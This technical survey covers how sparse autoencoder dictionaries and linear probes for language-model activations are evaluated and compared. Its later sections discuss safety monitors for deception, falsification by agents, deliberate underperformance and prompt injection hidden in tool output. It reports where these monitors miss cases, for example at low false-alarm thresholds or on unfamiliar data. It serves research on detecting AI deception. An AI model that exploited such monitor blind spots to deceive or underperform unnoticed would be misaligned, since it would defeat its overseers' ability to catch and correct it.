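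Karvonen and colleagues decided against a combined score because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise. They argue that any weights would therefore be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

### How often should one dictionary win on everything?

Without a combined score, an auditor can still reject any dictionary that another one dominates. This is usually called Pareto dominance, and the dictionaries that no other dominates form the Pareto front. Most of the eight metrics vary with sparsity, so Karvonen and colleagues advise designers to train a new kind of SAE at several sparsity levels and check that it extends the front. A better score at a single level might only reflect a different number of active features.

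With eight metrics, domination should be rare. Suppose that two dictionaries never tie and that each of $m$ metrics is equally likely to favour either one, independently of the others. One dictionary wins on every metric with probability $(1/2)^m$, and the other has the same chance, so the two are comparable with probability

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^m = 2^{1-m}.$$

If scores on different metrics are independent, the chance that one of two dictionaries beats the other on every metric is 50% for two metrics and 1 in 128, or 0.8%, for eight. Among 200 such dictionaries scored on eight metrics, about 150 would be on the Pareto front, so rejecting the dominated ones would hardly shorten the list.

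Real metrics are correlated, which makes domination more likely. Suppose the difference between two dictionaries on each of eight metrics is the sum of a general advantage, shared by all metrics, and a part specific to that metric. If these nine quantities are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution, the differences on any two metrics have a correlation of 0.5. The first dictionary wins on all eight metrics when the negative of the general advantage is smaller than every specific part. Because the distribution is symmetric, this negative is equally likely to be the smallest of the nine values as any specific part, so the probability is 1/9. The second dictionary has the same chance, so the pair is comparable with probability 2/9, or 22%.

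Noise, by contrast, can make two dictionaries look incomparable when one actually dominates. Suppose one dictionary is truly better on all eight metrics, each by one standard deviation of the noise in the difference. If the noise is normal and independent across metrics, each metric ranks the two correctly 84% of the time, but all eight do so only 25% of the time, so the dominance usually doesn't show in the table. A count of reversals therefore means little until we know how noisy the metrics are.

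### How large a difference has to be

In May 2026, Chanin measured this noise by running each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one published Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 features. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation, for example from which features it sampled.

If single scores have a standard deviation $s$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the wider limits of a $t$-distribution and requires a difference of about $3.9\,s$ for 95% confidence.

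| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

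For TPP with 50 features removed, another dictionary has to score almost twice as high as this SAE before a single comparison is reliable. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which was added to the suite after SAEBench came out, is among the most precise metrics.

These thresholds account only for variation in the evaluation. Retraining the same design with a new seed gives a different SAE with different scores. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, changing only how many nested groups each training step used. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores: four reconstruction scores, two from the 113-dataset probing test, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On SCR with 10 features removed, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds.

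An auditor may also want repeated training to find the same features, though this isn't among SAEBench's eight metrics. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extended the Matryoshka idea by giving every feature a fixed place in the order. On Gemma-2-2B, their SAEs learned features in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs did. On average, the features matched less well across seeds, although roughly the first thousand matched better.

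Chanin also checked how well the metrics agree when ranking the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four very different SAEs (two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active features) and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. Both figures are rough because each correlation involves only four SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Many of the scores are also versions of the same test with a different number of features, which should raise the average and makes the metrics' low agreement on the similar SAEs more striking.

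If score differences were normally distributed, one SAE in a pair would beat the other on all eight metrics about 18% of the time at a correlation of 0.44 and about 2% at 0.08. Most of the disagreement between metrics over similar SAEs is more likely due to noise than to the metrics measuring unrelated qualities, because the winner on many metrics changes with the training seed.

Two metrics have a more serious problem than noise. TPP scores with 50 or more features removed got worse during training on all four of the very different SAEs, and SCR scores with 10 removed got worse on both BatchTopK SAEs. Longer training should not make an SAE worse, so these results suggest that the metrics are flawed, but they don't prove it. Training might spread a concept over more features, so removing ten of them would remove less of the concept. Ruling this out requires data whose true features are known.

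### Dictionaries for data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. For each activation, the program selects which features are present, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions. An average activation contains 34 features. A few features are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to trees, in which a child feature can appear only with its parent (as "golden retriever" requires "dog") and two children of the same parent never appear together. The SAEs have room for only 4,096 features, because a real dictionary probably also has fewer features than the model it describes.

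Knowing the truth makes two scores possible. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{i(j)}$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the $L$ directions in the dictionary:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}|w_j\cdot d_{i(j)}| .$$

All directions have length one, so a perfect match contributes 1. The F1 score instead treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of its firings that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of true occurrences it catches, and

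$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A feature that catches 90% of occurrences but is right only 60% of the time scores 0.72.

Even F1 and MCC rank sparsity levels differently because of how they are defined. In Chanin's tests with 15 to 45 active features, F1 fell steadily as the number rose for four of the five designs, and for Matryoshka it peaked at about 25–30. MCC rose gently or levelled off. Allowing more active features raises recall but lowers precision, which F1 penalizes, whereas MCC measures only feature directions, not when features fire.

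*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two SAE features can have the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions, even if the reconstruction is perfect. For example, two dictionaries may each have an anger feature with the same direction, but one fires only on English text and the other only on French text. An auditor could use either feature to edit anger, but would need to know which texts each one covers to detect it.

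Reconstruction can also be misleading on this data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Matching Pursuit was evidently using accidental overlaps to reconstruct activations without finding the features behind them.

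But the ranking of designs depends on how researchers train and score them. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with their own training settings. They measured recovery by the similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary. The results below are for 20 active features.

| Design | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
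| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The two columns rank the designs in the same order, so TopK beats the rest on both and there is no trade-off. Matryoshka comes last here, although it did best in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't include plain TopK. Tests on synthetic data haven't settled whether Matryoshka SAEs recover more true features. A claim about a design should specify the training settings.

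### A perfect dictionary that loses

The same data can test the benchmark metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, five designs at seven sparsity levels, and added a perfect dictionary for comparison. This dictionary has the true directions of the first 4,096 features, which are broadly the most common ones, and its code contains their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. On SCR with 10 features removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary.

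This rules out the excuse for SCR, since no trained SAE isolates these features better than a dictionary that contains them exactly. Across the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even at the standard setting, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three altered versions of the data, with only five trained SAEs each.

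For TPP with 10 features removed, the correlation with MCC was about zero (−0.03) on features the SAEs were expected to learn. It was 0.42 on features they had no room for, which a valid metric should not track. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the probe could use 16 features and the task involved at least one feature the SAEs should have learned. But it stopped separating good dictionaries on tasks that involved a single such feature, where almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test can't validate them.

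Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also fitted logistic regressions, a standard supervised probe, to the artificial activations. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations are sums of feature directions, exactly as SAEs assume, so a mismatch with that assumption can't explain the gap.

### Dictionaries with random parts

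A metric should at least give a trained dictionary a clear lead over a random one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps random directions and trains only the encoder. The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, and training sets only its thresholds and decoder. The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features:

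| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with a given concept by chance.

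The trained SAE dominates the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder in the table, and no single baseline comes close to it in every column, so it is too strong to say that the baselines match it. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. But the lead can be surprisingly small. On one-feature probing, the trained SAE's advantage over the frozen decoder is 0.03, which is less than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for a single comparison.

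The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that any of its 73,728 directions starts close enough to a given true feature to reach it under the 0.8 limit. But a direction can be useful without reaching the feature. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction $0.8r+0.6f$ stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered one-feature probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. Even that limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction.

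In Chanin's audit, shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE left its scores on sparse probing and automated interpretability unchanged, because these tests use only the encoder. A second control randomized both the encoder and the decoder but kept the number of active features the same. This random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks in the audit, including 0.29 against 0.70 on RAVEL, 0.69 against 0.79 on automated interpretability and 0.74 against 0.86 on five-feature probing. The benchmarks can therefore detect training, but a probing accuracy of 0.74 is not evidence of it. Anyone proposing a new design should report a random baseline next to its score, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

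### Which disagreements are real?

A disagreement between two metrics is a trade-off only if both can measure the difference reliably and both track something an auditor wants. The Matryoshka reversal on Gemma-2-2B meets both conditions, although with less support than SAEBench's count of five wins suggests. TPP should not count as a win, SCR is weak evidence, and sparse probing adds little because Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores barely differ between designs. The remaining support comes from RAVEL and absorption. RAVEL is precise and directly measures how well an auditor can edit one fact without changing others, though a good score doesn't prove that the features are the model's own. Chanin did not audit absorption, but Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% there, which noise is unlikely to explain. An auditor who wants separate, editable concepts therefore has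 a reason to accept the worse reconstruction.

The conflict over sparsity is also real, because it persists on synthetic data, where the true features are known. An auditor who must avoid false alarms should choose fewer active features than one who must not miss anything. TPP and RAVEL both score best with many active features. The TPP result doesn't affect this choice, but the RAVEL result may matter to someone who edits features.

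As dictionaries get larger, reconstruction improves and absorption increases, which probably reflects a real trade-off. The fall in SCR is harder to interpret because SCR can also fall when the same dictionary trains for longer. The original design's win on one-feature probing is also doubtful because scores on that test differ so little.

Differences in how metrics rank SAE variants of the same design are mostly measurement error. A reversal between two such variants is worth explaining only if it persists when both the training and the evaluation are repeated with new seeds. If the winner on a metric changes, that metric can't be used to rank the two.

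## How should two probes for the same concept be compared?

Probes are easier to grade than dictionaries, because you can count how often a probe is right on labelled examples. But two probes for the same yes-or-no concept can still be incomparable, because one may miss fewer real cases while the other raises fewer false alarms.

### One concept, two kinds of error

Suppose a monitor flags every request whose probe score exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

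One probe ROC-dominates another if its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's and somewhere above it. The dominating probe detects at least as many harmful requests at any false-alarm rate. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes that every decision maker prefers it, whatever their losses and threshold. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with only two hypotheses, his general order for comparing experiments reduces to comparing two kinds of error, here false alarms and misses. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) spells out the argument for ROC curves.

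Blackwell's result assumes that the auditor makes the best use of each score. For example, if harmful requests tend to get low scores, the auditor should reverse the scores before drawing the curve. A monitor already in use can't make this correction without new labels, so its curve should be drawn from the original scores.

Here are two invented probes whose curves cross.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
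|---|---|---|
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 60% | 45% |
| Detection at 10% false alarms | 85% | 95% |
| Area under the curve | 0.901 | 0.943 |

If straight lines join these points to each other and to the corners of the plot, the curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%. Which probe is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each type of error is. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, B is better only when missing a harmful request is more than about 257 times as bad as a false alarm.

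An operator can also use both probes by sending a random half of the requests to A at its 1% threshold and the rest to B at its 10% threshold. This gives 5.5% false alarms and 77.5% detection. At the same false-alarm rate, A alone detects 72.5% and B alone 70%. A third probe must at least match the curve formed by all such mixtures to dominate both. Incomparable error matrices don't provide a minimum standard like this.

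### What the area under the curve hides

The AUROC that Deshpande measured is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. False-alarm rates above 10% carry nine tenths of the weight in that average. B's average detection rate in that range is 97.5% and A's is 92.5%, but a monitor limited to 1% false alarms never operates there.

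A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still perform badly at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of the falsified runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar gap. A monitor that used both activations and text features to detect high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% of those requests at a threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms. Another probe predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

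Selecting by AUROC can also pick the worse monitor. When Gao trained a refusal predictor for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant to keep false alarms within 10%, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test on data whose results Gao had already seen, but one example is enough to show that AUROC and performance at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

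A false-alarm budget must also state whether it applies to each check or each task. If a probe checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. An operator who pays for a human review of every flagged task should set the budget per task.

Setting the threshold also takes data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. For a 1% limit, the operator needs 299. The guarantee fails if the cases in deployment differ from those used to set the threshold. In the test with hidden instructions, two of Gao's thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 19–20%.

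Threshold mistakes can also go unnoticed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a deception probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced detection to 73.2%. AUROC would not have revealed the error because it uses no threshold.

### The best probe changes with the test set

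A ROC curve describes a probe's performance on one test set. To see how well probes perform on unfamiliar data, researchers use a transfer table, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. As in a table of benchmark scores, one probe dominates another if it scores at least as well in every column and better in at least one.

A probe's accuracy can drop sharply from one column to another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

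Good transfer means little if the datasets in the columns are too similar. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one of three subjects (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, chose harder columns. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions as itself and as characters such as a flat-earther, whose false answers the probes should flag. In the "own prompt" column, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the "shared prompt" column, both answers follow the character's prompt. The other three columns separate truth from things that usually accompany it: a likely answer, agreement with the character's beliefs, and compliance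 with instructions. The entries are AUROCs.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
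| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

None of the earlier probes is best on every measure. Among them, the role-play probe scores highest on own prompts, the paired-reply probe on shared prompts, and the single-question probe on compliance, where all the others score below chance.

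The new probe matches or beats every other probe in every column, so one probe can dominate the others in a transfer table. Its training data included true and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. This was meant to separate truth from both likelihood and compliance, so perfect scores in those two columns mostly show that the training worked as intended. The character columns are a fairer test, and the probe also stayed above 0.9 in them on two Gemma models. However, these scores are AUROCs, so another probe could still detect more lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

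The "Did you lie?" probe also changes rank between studies. Cooney and colleagues, who designed it, tested four lie detectors on versions of two Qwen models trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers (chance is 0.5). The probe scored 0.65, while another activation probe and a detector based on output probabilities scored 0.50–0.52. A language model that read the tested model's reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the test included only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Yet the same kind of probe did worst of the six on shared prompts. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B is poor at introspection, which might explain the low score, but von Klinski and colleagues got an even lower score, 0.171, on Gemma 4.

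If different kinds of lies need different probes, an auditor could choose a probe for the kind of lie they want to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on the same facts but with different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Across ten deception datasets, the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on a few held-out examples, had 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

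That last figure is too optimistic because the winner was chosen using the test results. When Natarajan and colleagues chose a winner on half of each dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the specialization is real. For example, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697.

Matching may not be enough to detect some lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses in seven datasets. In one dataset, the truth of an answer depends on the model's knowledge of hazardous subjects. Only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies in that dataset.

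In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such failures. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to one another, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there is a direction that works across these datasets, but training on one dataset doesn't find it.

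They could predict almost every entry in their transfer table from

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ is the transferred probe, $w_B$ is a probe trained on the test domain, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the two directions. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It makes sense that a probe transfers well when it scores examples much as a locally trained probe would. But an auditor needs labels from the new domain to train $w_B$, and with those labels could test the transferred probe directly.

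The same reversals occur with harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on nine kinds of data. One attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised no false alarms on very long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Another probe, which used the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average, missed none of those attacks but flagged 44% of the very long harmless prompts. Each probe had one fixed threshold, set on short prompts, so a different threshold might have narrowed the differences between them.

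To choose between designs, Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. These task-specific weights reflect how rare attacks are. The researchers still could not tell which of their top three designs was best, because the designs beat one another about half the time when the training seeds were resampled.

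The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the design of the probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each user's message and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They used 13 benchmarks and tested every probe on a dataset left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking it to read carefully barely changed the average, because gains on some datasets offset a fall in AUROC from 83 to 63 on another. Replacing "malicious" and "benign" with "A" and "B" preserved most of the gain in AUROC, but the original labels gave better detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

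Differences between probe designs can also be small. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained six designs on synthetic requests and tested them on six other datasets. An attention probe did best on the development data, but a probe that weights tokens by their own scores did slightly better on the test data.

How the activations are rescaled also affects how well a probe transfers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each transferred probe twice, once with activations rescaled using training-set statistics and once using test-set statistics. An auditor who deploys a probe has only the training-set statistics, so scores based on test-set statistics may be too high.

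### Banks of probes

A bank of linear probes gives one score for each of its directions. Without noise, weighted sums of these scores can give the score for any direction in the span of the bank's directions, and only for those. One bank is therefore at least as good as another for every audit exactly when its span contains the other's.

If the span of bank 1 contains every direction in bank 2, each bank 2 score is a weighted sum of bank 1 scores and can be computed from them. If bank 2 has a direction $u$ outside that span, some change $v$ in the activation is perpendicular to every direction in bank 1 but has $u\cdot v\ne0$. Adding $v$ changes a bank 2 score without changing any bank 1 score, so the bank 1 scores don't determine that bank 2 score. This second result assumes that activations can vary freely, because on a finite dataset a lookup table might recover the missing score.

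For example, a bank with directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ dominates a single probe along $(1,1,0)$, but is incomparable with a bank with directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. If two banks have fifty independent directions each, one span can contain the other only if the spans are equal, so two separately trained banks of the same size will almost always be incomparable.

Span doesn't measure how well separated the directions are. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$ span the whole plane, just as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ do. But to recover the second coordinate from the nearly parallel pair, you have to subtract one score from the other and multiply by 100. If the scores have independent noise of equal variance, this multiplies the noise's standard deviation by 141. When that noise is also normal with known variance, Hansen and Torgersen's theorem replaces span containment with the Loewner order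 on $B^\top B$, where the rows of $B$ are the bank's directions. Neither pair then ranks above the other, because the nearly parallel pair is worse for recovering the second coordinate, but averaging its scores halves the noise variance along the direction between them.

Real banks can contain such near-duplicates. Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85. A bank of many deception probes may therefore provide fewer distinct readings than its size suggests.

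A sufficient span also doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe will use it well. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. They also refitted probes on each test dataset using only the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most.

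| Test data | Transferred probe | Refitted in 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a report on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Maintaining the lie when questioned | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 directions contained the information, but the transferred probe weighted them badly. Probes retrained on the original data with only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions nearly matched the refitted probes, but choosing those directions required labels from the test data. Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe each direction and rate how well it would generalize. Using the 19 top-rated directions closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on underperformance.

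### Accuracy against complexity

A complex probe may do well because it has learned the task itself, even if the activations don't make the concept easy to read. Researchers first met this problem when probing for grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave random labels to words as a control task and subtracted a probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task. A large difference suggests that the probe did not simply memorize. Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels and describe the probe. The number of bits needed to describe the probe depends on which probes the researcher assumes in advance to be likely.

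Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* for reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its simplicity. They trained probes of varying complexity and plotted the Pareto front. One of their complexity measures was how well a probe could memorize shuffled labels.

Looking only at the simplest probes gave the absurd result that a code merely identifying each word beat the activations of BERT, a language model, on easy tasks such as labelling parts of speech. The word itself is nearly enough to determine the answer in these tasks, and a very simple probe can't use much else. Looking only at the most accurate probes reveals little about the activations, because a powerful enough probe can work out the answer from any faithful encoding of the sentence.

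The area under the front, called the Pareto hypervolume, reduces the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to one number, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting it alone. The area also depends on the range of complexity it covers. Suppose one representation allows 80% accuracy at any complexity above 1, while another allows 50% between 1 and 5 and 95% after that. The first has the larger area up to a complexity of 10 (7.2 versus 6.75), but the second has the larger area up to 20 (16.25 versus 15.2).

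Work on safety probes now relies mainly on unfamiliar test sets to expose memorization, and treats complexity as the amount of computation a probe needs. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while running Llama 3.3 70B as a separate monitor needs about 140 billion. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

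A cascade combines a probe with a language model by sending the model only the cases where the probe is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues found that cascades beat either method alone at a range of computing budgets. Kramár and colleagues' cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. They also found that cascades with Flash did better than cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost they considered.

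Training cost can also matter. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A design found by automated search reached 2.53% when trained only on short prompts.

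## Do good scores predict which tools help in practice?

The scores discussed so far measure a dictionary or a probe by itself. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how well these tools work in practice for steering a model, detecting a concept and finding a hidden flaw. The usual scores only weakly predict success at these jobs. When a tool fails, the information is often there, but the user picks the wrong feature or misreads the evidence, so a failure doesn't prove that the tool's representation is bad.

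### Steering

To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher picks a feature and adds its decoder direction $v$ to the activation while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m\, v .$$

Here $m$ is a typical scale for the feature, such as its largest activation, and the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to give each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, one each for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but an answer that ignores the instruction scores 0 however often it mentions the concept.

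In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more understandable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, and its steering with the average AxBench score for 100 of its features.

Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This is the share of SAE pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair is also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

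The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 among those with 160 or 320, and −0.22 among those with 520. Each of these groups has only 15 SAEs, and only the sparsest group's correlation is clearly different from zero. Interpretability scores may therefore give some guidance to an auditor with very sparse dictionaries, but probably not to one with dense dictionaries.

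Many features do little when someone turns them up. Wang and colleagues looked for those that most change how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, and kept the subset that steered best for each SAE. The average steering score more than doubled on all three models, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B. Some of the increase may come from choosing the subset by its steering results. Wang and colleagues also report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier way of selecting features, but their published averages for the three models imply improvements of 13–41%.

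Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from this selection. They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection and may even reverse, but the correlation doesn't use the steering scores after selection. Suppose selection raises an interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The interpretable SAE still steers better, even though it gained 100% and the other gained 150%. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit from selection, but not that it is irrelevant among the most useful features.

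Sparsity and reconstruction error did no better in a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak added. They found the SAE features that consistently changed on the request's own tokens, then shifted those features back while the model answered. Stronger shifts make the model safer but damage its general knowledge, fluency and ability to follow instructions, so each SAE has a curve of safety against utility.

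They drew these curves for 13 of Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs. Neither the number of active features nor the unexplained variance consistently predicted which SAE had the better curve. But all 13 were reasonably good dictionaries, and Assogba and colleagues still expect very poor reconstruction to hurt.

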